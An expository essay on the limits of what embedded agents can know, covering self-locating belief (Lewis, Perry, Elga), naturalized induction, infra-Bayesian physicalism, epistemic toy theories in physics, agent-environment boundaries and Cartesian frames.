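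Their most informative experiment involves a trap. The agent has to learn which of two arms wins 70 per cent of the time and which wins 30 per cent. In a safe world there is nothing else to learn, but in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe, with a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities about which arm is better but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe.

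When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that knew this did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, and both had a catastrophe rate of 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1 per cent of worlds were risky had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent. Its median regret, the expected reward it lost by not following the best policy, was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse because of its caution, with a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

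The Bayesian agent gave the risky worlds a probability of 1 per cent, so the true world was among its hypotheses and its disaster was not a failure of realizability. The regret figures imply runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. An agent that keeps pulling that arm until the first catastrophe would meet one in about 63 per cent of such runs. This is close to the reported rate, so the agent probably did learn the truth from the first catastrophe. By the mixture bound, its low prior for risky worlds added fewer than eight bits to its predictive loss, even allowing for its uncertainty about which arm was better, but it also suffered a loss of 1,000. A learner can therefore meet the Bayesian standard for prediction in a world it had considered possible and still do terribly.

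The infra-Bayesian agent also had the true world among its possibilities, since its two families of worlds covered everything the experiment could produce. The experiment therefore compares ways of handling a bad prior. It does not test the harder case for which Appel and Kosoy designed the theory, in which the agent can describe the world only in part. Aryal and colleagues' program handles only small sets of hypotheses and single-step decisions, and it cannot currently represent an environment that contains the agent.

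## Knowing what the world is like without knowing which part of it one is

Even if an agent has a complete and correct description of its world and can work out everything that follows from it, it may not know which thing in the description is itself.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows this and every other fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of the world equally well, so neither can identify his own viewpoint.

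If the first god found out that he lives on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, but not a new fact about what the world is like, since he already knew all of those. Lewis concludes that some knowledge is self-locating, meaning that it concerns who, where or when one is.

Lewis makes this exact by treating a belief as placing the believer in a set of possible individuals. On a common view, a belief instead places the actual world in a set of possible worlds. Philosophers often represent each of Lewis's possibilities as a *centred world*, which consists of a world, a time and an individual. The gods have ruled out every world but one, but each still has two centred worlds left, one for each god he might be.

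In *Frege on Demonstratives*, Perry (1977) describes Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he does not know who or where he is until he is ready to say that *this* is aisle five, floor six, and that *he* is Lingens.

Lewis points out that the books could help Lingens if he combined them with what he perceives. Suppose he reads that the only man under a broken lamp is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five. He looks up, sees a broken lamp, and concludes that he is Lingens and is in aisle five. But this inference needs the premise "I am under a broken lamp", which is already self-locating and which he learned by looking, not by reading.

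A complete description of the world is like a map without a "you are here" mark. More memory would let an agent store a more detailed description, but it still wouldn't show the agent where it is. The agent has to work that out by matching its own experience to some place in the description. If only one place fits, the agent knows its location. If two places fit, better sensors will help only if they register something different in each.

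The same problem arises with time. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he lies awake all night, and so knows that he is awake at 3:49, but does not know that it is 3:49 *now*. Lewis adds that such a map leaves something out without misrepresenting the countryside.

Alexei, the video-game player, does not have this problem with his game, because his model of it already specifies what will appear on *his* screen.

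### Do the gods lack an ordinary fact?

Robert Stalnaker denies that the gods know everything about their world. He holds that someone who does not know who he is always lacks information about which world is actual. If the god on the tallest mountain is named Max and the other is named Bo, there is another possible world just like theirs except that Max and Bo have traded places. A god who wonders which mountain he lives on is wondering which of these two worlds is actual, and that is an ordinary question of fact.

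On this view, the two worlds have the same mountains, manna and thunderbolts, and differ only in which individual plays which part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), Stalnaker concedes that his approach requires such differences, which not everyone accepts.

Lewis had already replied to a version of the objection. Even if both worlds are possible, and Max knows that his is the one where Max lives on the tallest mountain, he may still not know which of the two mountains in that world he lives on. If he said "I am on the tallest mountain", he would express a fact he knows, that Max is there. But since he does not know that he is Max, he does not know that his sentence expresses that fact.

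Stalnaker could answer that Max cannot know which world is actual without knowing which god he is. The dispute then depends on whether someone can think about a particular individual, who is in fact himself, without recognizing himself. A description of the mountains, the weather and the arrangement of matter fits both of Stalnaker's worlds equally well. If Stalnaker is right, we should call that description incomplete, but either way a god could not tell from it which god he is.

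### Is self-locating belief a special kind of belief?

In another of Perry's stories, he follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realizes that he is that shopper. In Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's version, a shopper looking for Clark Kent keeps passing Superman, and he too changes what he does when he discovers that the two are the same person. Cappelen and Dever, like Ofra Magidor, conclude that cases like Perry's are examples of Gottlob Frege's older puzzle about how a person can believe something about an object under one name but not under another.

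Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone cannot resolve self-locating ignorance. Telling the shopper that Superman is Clark Kent can help him, but telling a god that Max is the god on the tallest mountain cannot, because he already knows it. This is a good reply if the gods are possible, but the example is strange. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people in ordinary cases nearly always have a description they take to fit only themselves, and then a suitable fact does seem to resolve their ignorance. The defender can say, as Lewis did about Lingens, that taking the description to fit oneself is already a self-locating belief, though a sceptic need not accept that.

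Perry's second argument does not need strange cases. Suppose you and I both believe that a bear is about to attack me. I curl up into a ball, and you run for help. We agree about the facts but behave differently, and the obvious explanation is that only I believe "a bear is about to attack *me*".

Cappelen and Dever attribute the difference to ability instead. You and I may both want me to roll up, but only I can directly make my body do it. They also imagine a god who closes a door just by thinking "the door is closed", apparently without thinking about himself. Similarly, if designers wired the command "robot 7 turns left" to robot 7's wheels, the robot could steer without any belief about which robot it is.

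Cappelen and Dever are probably right that not every agent needs self-locating beliefs to act, though people may need them, and some philosophers doubt that differences in ability can explain all of human planning. But their argument is only about action, and an agent can also need such beliefs to predict what it will see. A robot with a complete description of a building that contains ten robots, including itself, can work out what each camera will record next, but it cannot tell what it will see unless it knows which camera is its own.

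### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

A complete description can also make an agent less sure of its place in the world. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil is in a fortress on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. People he knows to be truthful send him a message telling him that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the fortress. The duplicate has experiences indistinguishable from his and is reading the same message. If the duplicate does not surrender, they will torture him.

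Before the message, Dr. Evil could be sure of who he was. Elga argues that he should now be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender. He cannot use his memories of an evil childhood to work out which one he is, because the duplicate has the same memories. He can still trust them as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil.

Elga's general principle is that if two centred worlds belong to the same possible world, and the individuals at their centres are in indistinguishable states, they deserve equal credence, meaning an equal degree of belief. He supports it with a story about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, experimenters toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up in the same state of mind. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe:

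1. The probability of heads is 10 per cent.
2. It is still 10 per cent on the assumption that he is Al.
3. It is still 10 per cent on the assumption that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads, *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

Only one set of probabilities satisfies all three:

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

So he should give each identity a probability of one-half.

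The third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up: Al if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes should still think heads has a probability of 10 per cent. He already knew that someone with these memories would wake either way, so waking has taught him nothing about the coin.

A critic who thinks that Al may trust his memories can reject this step. Suppose that Al, when both wake, is 90 per cent confident that he is Al. The probability that he is Al and the coin landed heads is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that he is the duplicate and it landed tails is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Given the third claim's assumption, heads would therefore have a probability of one-half. The third claim gives 10 per cent only if Al already thought he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate,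 so it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Elga's best support for it is that, under the critic's rule, whoever wakes would assign heads a probability of one-half, although he knew beforehand that heads was unlikely and that somebody would wake feeling just like this.

In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles of this kind usually involve confusing risk with uncertainty. The coin has a known chance of landing heads, but Dr. Evil knows of no chance process that decided whether he would be the original or the duplicate. He might therefore be uncertain without having a reason to settle on a probability of exactly one-half. Weatherson also argues that indifference principles tend to produce incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical situations. These objections count against the precise number, but they give Dr. Evil no obvious reason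 to remain certain that he is not the duplicate.

Elga's principle does not require anyone to take ordinary sceptical scenarios seriously. The robot watching the street could still start out favouring the world where its camera works, because the principle rules out such a bias only between two places in the same world. Elga borrows an example from Hartry Field in which a man dusting brains in vats notices that their experiences come from a program about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If the man is confident that many of the brains are in the same state as he is, he should think he is probably one of them.

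Elga is somewhat uneasy about what this implies. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his fortress with hundreds of brains that share his state of mind and will be tortured if they *do* surrender. His enemies could respond by creating thousands more that will be tortured if they don't, and he could then add millions to his own side.

### Which events are the agent's observations?

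Researchers who design learning agents have encountered a more technical version of the same gap. A theory of physics describes particles, fields or cells, but it does not specify which physical events are an agent's observations. To test the theory against its observations, the agent therefore needs a *bridge rule*, which links physical states to what it observes.

Imagine a world made of a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. An agent knows the law that governs the cells and has worked out the whole history. Two copies of the agent exist, one with its sensor at cell 2 and the other at cell 7. So far the agent has observed 1, 0, 1.

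| Step | Cell 2 | Cell 5 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can predict every cell at step 4, but not what it will observe. It will observe 1 if its sensor is at cell 2 and 0 if its sensor is at cell 7. Elga's principle assigns each location a probability of one-half. When the agent then observes a 1, it learns that it is the copy at cell 2, but nothing new about the grid.

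Cell 5 shows why the choice of bridge rule needs some restriction. A rule that swaps 0s and 1s also extracts the record 1, 0, 1 from that cell, although no agent is there. With a complicated enough rule, an agent could extract its record from almost any changing pattern, and it could then learn nothing from its observations about which physical theory is true.

Rob Bensinger discussed this problem in a series of LessWrong posts beginning with *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013). He used the name *naturalized induction* for the task of designing a learner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world. Such a learner has to weigh pairs of hypotheses, one about physics and one about the bridge, and prefer simple bridges as well as simple physics. AIXI has no separate hypotheses about the bridge, because each of its hypotheses is a program that outputs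 its observations directly. A program that simulates a whole universe must also contain instructions for finding one agent's sensor in it, which make the program longer and lower its weight.

Caspar Oesterheld argued in *Naturalized Induction* (2017) that the problem affects decisions as well as learning. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, an agent considers how likely each possible world is, given what it has observed and what it might do. But "observation" and "action" are mental terms, and a model of the world such as a cellular automaton is described only in physical ones. Until somebody specifies which patterns of cells count as an agent making a given observation, the agent cannot tell which worlds its evidence rules out.

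It is also unclear how to count copies. Suppose a second possible world contains the record 1, 0, 1 only once, and the agent initially considers both worlds equally likely. If the agent considers only whether each world contains its record, the odds stay even. If it instead weights each world by the number of places it could be there, the first world, which has two copies, becomes twice as likely as the second. Elga's principle does not settle which method is right, because it compares places within one world.

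### Doing without a privileged observer

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy tried to remove the bridge rule from the agent's hypotheses. The hypotheses in her theory describe the world from outside, with no cell marked as the agent's sensor. The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent judges each plan by the worst case its hypotheses allow.

Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs. The agent can be logically uncertain about these outputs. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, a world runs a program if its physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. A computer that calculates and prints the millionth digit of π runs a program for that digit, because it would have printed something else if the digit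 were different. A wall on which somebody happened to paint the same digit does not run the program, because the paint would be the same whatever the digit was.

The agent knows its own source code, so it can look for worlds that run its program and work out what would happen if that program chose one action or another. In the row of cells, copies at cell 2 and cell 7 run the same program on the same record up to step 3. The agent chooses for both and does not have to decide which one it is. It can work out that one copy will observe 1 and the other 0. Lewis would say the agent still lacks a piece of knowledge, but the theory can recommend an action without it.

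The main objection is that such an agent is limited in what it can value. The bridge transform can establish that a world must be running a program, but never that it isn't. An agent that wants to prevent a program that amounts to somebody's suffering therefore has no reason to act against it, because in the worst case the program is running whatever the agent does. To avoid this, Kosoy requires that running more programs never makes a world worse. This *monotonicity principle* implies that a world containing a life of pure suffering is at least as good as an otherwise identical world without it. Kosoy acknowledged that this conflicts with common moral intuitions. Anyone who wants an agent to prevent suffering, and not merely to improve existing lives, has a strong reason to reject the principle or look for another way to identify which programs a world runs.

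## Whether the limit belongs to the agent, the environment or the relation between them

A limit on what an embedded agent can know may be a defect of the agent, a feature of the environment, or a result of the relation between them. For example, a robot that watches a street through a camera cannot tell whether a machine behind the lens is faking its pictures. This limit might come from the robot, which has only one camera, or from the world, which may contain such machines. It might also come from how the two are connected, even if neither is unusual in itself.

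To decide whether a limit belongs to the agent, the environment or the relation between them, we can change either the agent or the environment, keep the other fixed, and see whether the limit disappears. Suppose a fault makes a robot add numbers wrongly. A robot without the fault would add them correctly in the same environment, and the faulty robot would make the same mistakes in a different one, so the limit belongs to the robot. If some events in an environment happen by chance, no agent there can be certain of them in advance, however capable it is and wherever it is located, so that limit belongs to the environment.

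Some relational limits depend on how the agent's abilities compare with what the environment requires. Whether a person can reach a shelf, for example, depends on both her height and the shelf's. Other relational limits depend on the agent's position. Without a mirror or a camera, a person can't see the back of her own head, but someone behind her can, even if his eyesight is no better than hers.

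The result of the test depends on which replacement agents and worlds we allow. Every limit disappears if we replace the agent with an omniscient one, or the world with one where there is nothing to know. The test is more informative if we allow only agents that could exist in the same world, and only worlds that still contain the kind of fact the original agent was trying to learn. The table marks the limits that only an impossible agent would escape.

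| Limit | Same world, different agent | Same agent, different world | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera's pictures fit two worlds equally well | A sensor that the machine does not cover removes it, but more memory does not | It disappears if the two worlds produce even slightly different pictures | Relation of sensor to world |
| Something may have rewritten the agent's memory | Only a memory beyond the world's reach removes it completely, and no embedded agent has one | It disappears if the laws protect memories | Relation of memory to world |
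| The agent has no room for a complete description | An agent with enough states removes it | It disappears in a small enough world, or one with strict enough laws | Relation of size |
| Two present states of the world differ only outside the observer (Breuer) | More memory does not help if something outside can still vary on its own, but an outside observer can tell the states apart | It disappears if the laws tie everything else to the observer | Relation of part to whole |
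| A device cannot correctly answer "Is your answer 'no'?" | No improvement helps, but a bystander can say what the device answered | No world helps | Relation of the device to the question |
| Two devices with independent setups cannot infer each other | No improvement helps | It disappears if the laws link the setups | Relation between the devices |
| A reasoner cannot define truth for its whole language or prove that its own proofs are sound | A stronger reasoner can do this for a weaker one, but not for itself | No world helps | Relation of the reasoner to itself |
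| The true world is not among the agent's hypotheses | A longer list helps if the agent can calculate what the new hypotheses predict | It disappears in a simple enough world | Relation of computing power, or a defect if the agent merely left out an easy hypothesis |
| The agent cannot work out in time what follows from a correct description | A faster agent can answer more questions, but no program can answer every question about the Game of Life | It disappears in a world with easier regularities | Partly the agent, partly the environment |
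| A god knows every fact about his world except which god he is | More facts about the world do not help, but a god with a distinctive view could locate himself | It disappears if the two gods see different things | Relation of the knower to his place |

Most of the rows attribute the limit to a relation between the agent and its environment, but that relation can be of two quite different kinds. If it is one of size or power, an agent can do better by growing, although in the model of Lewandowski and colleagues it can never outgrow its environment. Growing does not help if the limit comes from the agent's position, and a less capable agent in the right place may do better.

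Orseau and Ring give an extreme example that concerns reward instead of knowledge. If an environment contains an agent's code, it can treat that agent differently from all others. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent does as well as every other agent in all environments, and each agent fails in its own bad environment only because it is the one singled out there.

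### Laws that hide part of the world

Physics offers the best case for attributing the limit to the environment. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) uses "epistemic horizon" for any situation in which an agent cannot obtain a complete account of a physical phenomenon. It lists many possible sources, including chaos, limited precision, self-reference, chance, and laws under which two kinds of system never interact.

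Chance is the clearest environmental limit on this list. Two other limits belong to the relation between agent and environment, even though the laws of physics create them, because they depend on what the agent is made of or where it is. If two kinds of system never interact, no improvement would let an agent made of one kind learn about the other, but an agent made of that other kind could easily do so. Similarly, no signal can ever reach us from some regions of the universe, but anyone who lived there could observe them.

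The best-known limit on what an agent can know is Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum theory, by which nobody can be certain of both the exact position and momentum of a particle. Physicists disagree about whether the particle has both properties but we cannot find them out, or whether there is nothing more to find out. To study the first possibility, Robert Spekkens invented a simple world in which everything has definite properties but nobody can know all of them.

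*In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* (Spekkens, 2004) starts with a system that is always in one of four states, numbered 1 to 4. Two questions are enough to identify the state, such as "Is it 1 or 2?" and "Is it 1 or 3?" Spekkens's *knowledge balance principle* is that an observer who knows as much as possible has answers to exactly half of the questions, so she can at best narrow the state down to two possibilities.

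The principle implies that measuring a system can disturb it. Suppose the observer knows that the state is 1 or 3, and then asks whether it is 1 or 2. If the answer is yes, she can work out that the state was 1 before she asked. If the measurement left the state unchanged, she would now know more than the principle allows. So the measurement must disturb the system, which may afterwards be in state 1 or state 2, and she cannot tell which.

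From this principle and a few other assumptions, Spekkens derives close analogues of many quantum phenomena, such as teleportation and the impossibility of copying an unknown state. He takes this as evidence that quantum states represent incomplete knowledge. But the toy world has no counterpart to the violations of Bell's inequalities, which are correlations between distant systems that no theory of this local kind can explain.

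Spekkens assumes the restriction on knowledge rather than deriving it from anything about observers. *Is the quantum state real?* (2014), a review of the debate, describes this principle as "imposed by hand" but suggests that a lack of fine-grained control over the system could produce it. We cannot apply the variation test to Spekkens's original theory because the theory does not describe a physical observer that we could replace.

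*Toys can't play* (Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio, 2022) added physical observers to this world while keeping its restriction. An observer's memory is another toy system, and a measurement is an interaction that copies something about the object into the memory. These observers can reason about each other's knowledge without contradiction, but they can do little else. For example, they cannot choose which of two overlapping states, such as "1 or 2" and "1 or 3", to put a system in.

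### Deriving the restriction from the laws

Fankhauser and colleagues take the opposite approach in their *nomic toy theory*, named after the Greek word for law, which contains no rule about knowledge. Every particle has an exact position and momentum, and the laws are deterministic and reversible. An agent is a physical system of the same kind as the things it studies. It can be as simple as a pointer on a scale, and what it knows depends only on where the pointer is. The agent knows the pointer's position at the start, but not its momentum.

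To measure a particle's position, the agent lets its pointer interact with the particle. The laws then change the four quantities as follows:

| Quantity | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle's position | x | x | stays at 3 |
| Particle's momentum | p | p − P | changes from 7 to 5 |
| Pointer's position | X | X + x | changes from 0 to 3 |
| Pointer's momentum | P | P | stays at 2 |

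The pointer moves by 3, so the agent learns that the particle's position is 3. But the interaction has also changed the particle's momentum by an amount equal to the pointer's momentum, which the agent does not know. The laws do not allow a measurement without this change because, like the laws of ordinary mechanics, they have a mathematical property called *symplecticity*. This property ties any effect on a position to a matching effect on a momentum.

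Measuring the momentum first, with a second pointer for the position, does not solve the problem. Suppose the particle again starts at position 3 with momentum 7, and the pointers have unknown momenta of 2 and 4. The first pointer correctly records a momentum of 7, but the interaction moves the particle to position 5. The second pointer then records 5 and changes the momentum to 3. From the two readings, the agent can work out that the particle had position 5 and momentum 7 between the measurements, but it does not know the particle's original position or its current momentum.

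Measuring the first pointer's momentum in advance does not help either. A third pointer could measure it, but the interaction would shift the first pointer by an amount that depends on the third pointer's unknown momentum. The agent would then no longer know where the first pointer started, so it could not interpret that pointer's reading. Adding a fourth pointer to measure the third would create the same problem, as would every further pointer.

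The main theorem of the paper specifies which quantities an agent can learn together. Consider quantities of the form ax + bp, where a and b are fixed numbers. An agent can learn two such quantities, ax + bp and cx + dp, in one measurement only if their *Poisson bracket* is zero. For a single particle, the bracket is

ad − bc.

For position, a is 1 and b is 0. For momentum, c is 0 and d is 1. Their bracket is 1, so the agent cannot learn both. For several particles, we calculate the bracket for each particle and add the results. The distance between two particles, x₁ − x₂, and their total momentum, p₁ + p₂, have a bracket of 1 − 1 = 0. An agent can therefore learn both, even though it cannot learn both the position and the momentum of either particle. In general, n particles have 2n positions and momenta, and the agent can learn at most n independent quantities of this form. Spekkens assumed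 the same restriction.

By the variation test, the limit belongs to the relation between the agent and the laws, although the paper's title suggests that the laws are responsible. If we keep the laws but give the agent direct access to its own momentum, it can correct for the kick and learn everything. Fankhauser and colleagues point this out, and they list the laws and the definition of the agent as separate ingredients of the result. The limit also disappears if we keep the agent but change the laws so that pointers can record without kicking.

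The derivation therefore still assumes a restriction on knowledge, but a smaller one than Spekkens does. Spekkens assumes that observers can know at most half of what there is to know about anything. In the nomic theory, the agent has direct access to only half of its own state, and the laws then prevent it from learning more than half of the state of anything else. A critic could ask why an agent's knowledge should depend on positions alone, since something in a brain or a computer might respond to both the position and the momentum of its parts. Fankhauser and colleagues answer that an agent cannot know its own momentum before it has measured anything. They also argue that the usual claim that ordinary mechanics allows exact measurements of both quantities assumes a measuring device whose initial momentum is already known.

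They exclude prior knowledge of the particle for the same reason. An agent that already knew the particle's momentum could measure its position and have a complete description of its state before the measurement. But it would have had to acquire that knowledge through an earlier interaction, which the theorem also covers. This is a fair requirement for an embedded agent, because its knowledge has to come from somewhere in the world.

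### Weak eyes or fog

The variation test assumes that we can say which things belong to the agent and which to the environment. The standard model of an agent with limited senses shows how difficult this can be. A *partially observable Markov decision process* consists of

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action;
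- a *reward function*, which gives the reward for each action in each state;
- a set of observations, and an *observation function*, which gives the probability of each observation in each state.

The agent never sees the state. It receives an observation and uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the different states.

Suppose our robot looks at a distant traffic light, which is either red or green, and reads it correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the robot starts with even odds and reads "red", its odds become 4 to 1 in favour of red. That accuracy could result from a scratched lens on a clear day or a perfect lens in fog. The observation function is the same in both cases, so the robot's odds are too.

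An engineer could polish the lens or wait for the fog to lift, and either would change the observation function. The function describes how a particular sensor performs in a particular world, so it belongs to neither alone. Whether we attribute the limit to the agent or the environment also depends on where we draw the boundary between them. A scratched lens is a defect in the agent if the agent is the whole robot, but an obstruction in the environment, like fog, if the agent is only the computer inside.

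In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) finds a similar ambiguity in the theory of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. One example is a program that learns to play video games from shrunken copies of the screen. The step that shrinks the pictures could count as part of the agent or the environment. The program behaves identically either way, but whether it satisfies a theorem's assumptions can depend on the choice.

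Jiang's simplest example has two equally common situations and one available action, which brings a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner's only hypothesis is that the expected reward is always 0.5. If the environment presents two distinct situations, the hypothesis is wrong about both. But if we count whatever prevents the learner from telling the situations apart as part of the environment, then the environment presents only one situation, with a reward of 1 half the time, and the hypothesis is correct.

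So whether the learner's hypotheses include the truth depends on which way the boundary is drawn, even though the learner receives the same data and makes the same predictions either way. When the learner fits the data perfectly, a standard guarantee also gives a different minimum average reward for each description, 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. The actual average is 0.5 in both cases because only one action is available.

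Jiang treats some facts about learning as independent of where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. One is the average reward that a given way of acting brings from the start. He also proves guarantees whose assumptions refer only to averages over the data, so whether those assumptions hold does not depend on the boundary either. Two people can therefore agree on how often the robot will be wrong about the traffic light even if they disagree about whether the robot or the fog is to blame.

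Whether an event counts as random can depend on how we describe the environment. Jiang notes that a game with random events becomes deterministic if we include the computer's random number generator in its state. The player still cannot predict the events, but now because part of the state is hidden, and better access could reveal it. Randomness is a feature of the environment that prevents every agent from predicting events only if there is no such hidden part.

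### Is there a correct place to draw the boundary?

Reinforcement learning researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) that whether something is an agent depends on how we choose to describe it. They start from a common account in which an agent has four properties, and claim that we can establish each one only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the system itself does not determine.

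1. An agent has a *boundary*. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what she is doing, the stick can count as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
2. An agent is the *source of its actions*. Whether a causal model contains such a source depends on which variables the theorist includes in the model.
3. An agent has *goals*. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as pursuing the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. We need some further principle to exclude goals like these.
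4. An agent *adapts*. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It is not adaptive if we count only changes to the rule.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is frame-dependent because each of its parts is. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of reference frames to later work.

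The first property matters most here because, if there are several acceptable boundaries, there may be several acceptable answers to where a limit lies. But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is stronger than their examples support. Drawing the boundary on either side of Bohr's stick may be reasonable, but drawing it around half of the person's brain and the far side of the moon would be unreasonable. They mention that we might prefer frames that help us explain and predict what happens, but say it is unclear which principles of this kind are defensible.

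Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change whether the limit applies, as well as which side we attribute it to. Suppose a three-lamp agent has no room to record the state of its ten-lamp world, but two neighbouring lamps carry information it lacks. If we redraw the boundary to include those lamps, the agent has five lamps and may have enough room. Similarly, a person and a notebook together can store things that the person alone cannot. This does not show that the original agent could remember more, because redrawing the boundary gives us a different, larger agent.

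If we extend the boundary to include all ten lamps, nothing is left outside the agent. Its state then trivially matches the state of the world, and Breuer's theorem no longer applies, because the observer is not a proper part of the system it observes. But if the agent answers questions with lamp 1, it still cannot correctly answer "Is your answer 'no'?" This limit applies wherever we put the boundary, provided that the agent has to answer and both answers are possible.

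Demski and Garrabrant attribute paradoxes of self-reference to the lack of a crisp boundary between agent and environment. The ten-lamp example suggests a different explanation, because the boundary there is crisp but the agent's own answer is one of the facts it can be asked about. A dualistic agent avoids the problem because its beliefs are not among the facts of its environment, not simply because its boundary is crisp.

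### What the theorist has and the agent lacks

Every formal theory of embedded agency describes a world from the outside. The theories differ in how much the theorist can specify and in what the agent lacks.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring deny the agent almost everything. The agent is a string of bits that the environment stores, can modify and runs, and its designers control only the bits it starts with. The best agent is the initial string π₁, of at most a certain length, with the highest value V. To calculate the value of a history h of the agent's contents so far, the designers consider every possible next string π:

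V(h) = sum over all π of ρ(π given h) × [γ × u(h, π) + V(h, π)].

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into π, u is the utility of the history once π is added to it, and γ is the weight the designers give to that moment. The last term adds the value of everything that might happen afterwards.

The designers supply ρ, u, γ and the maximum length, and the agent doesn't have to represent any of them. Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent in the Game of Life whose utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. The best initial string is the one expected to keep the heart intact longest, perhaps by avoiding patterns that drift towards it. The agent might do this without representing that its heart matters. Orseau and Ring build on *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), in which the utility function is also external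 to both the agent and its environment, and defines the designer's problem.

This definition also has no fixed agent boundary. Once the environment starts running, the agent's pattern may move away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring describe the later strings as the utility function's window onto the environment, which could even cover all of it. The designers' way of assigning value persists through these changes.

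They acknowledge that the programmers are part of the environment too. Their definition compares the results of all possible initial strings and selects the best, so it doesn't have to solve the problem of an agent that reasons about itself. The selected string may or may not reason about itself well, depending on what its environment rewards. But somebody has to make the comparison. If the programmers try, they face the same problem, because they are embedded agents calculating the consequences of their own actions.

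In Wolpert's theory of inference, the theorist specifies the set U of possible histories and decides which features of a history count as a device's question and answer. The theory does not require the device to have a list of the members of U or to know which features count as its own answer.

### Observing and controlling

Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant developed, treat the boundary itself as something the theorist chooses. His *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents them as a way to add a first-person perspective to a third-person set of all possible worlds. As Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define it in *Cartesian Frames*, a frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts:

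- the *agent* is a set A of options;
- the *environment* is a set E of ways the environment can be;
- a function assigns a possible world in W to each combination of an option and a way the environment can be.

A frame can be drawn as a table, with the agent choosing the row and the environment the column. Suppose the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and can see the weather first. It has four options:

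| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | umbrella | no rain, umbrella |
| Never carry it | no umbrella | no rain, no umbrella |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella | no rain, no umbrella |
| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella | no rain, umbrella |

An agent that cannot see the weather has only the first two rows, so seeing means having more options rather than receiving a signal. An agent can *observe* whether something is true if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first when the thing is true and the second when it is false. The agent with four rows can observe whether it is raining. An agent can *control* whether something is true if one of its options guarantees that it is true and another guarantees that it is false. Both agents can control whether they carry an umbrella.

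Garrabrant proves that no agent can observe anything it controls. Suppose an agent could both control and observe some fact S. Because it controls S, it has one option that guarantees S and another that prevents S. Because it observes S, it must also have an option that prevents S if S is true and guarantees S if S is false. Under that option, S would be true exactly when S was false, so no such option exists.

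The map-maker whose road always goes the opposite way from her published map is an example of this theorem. She controls the route, because publishing "south" sends the road north and publishing "north" sends it south. So she cannot make her published map depend on the route. She may still know where the road will go, just as someone who decides to take an umbrella knows she will have one.

"Observe" is therefore narrower than "know" in one respect and broader in another. An agent with only one option counts as observing everything, because it has no other option to switch to. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor may hit the Earth before the agent is born. The agent counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, although it never exists if the meteor strikes. Garrabrant accepts this result because he is interested in which facts a choice can depend on, and an agent that does not exist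 has no choices to adjust.

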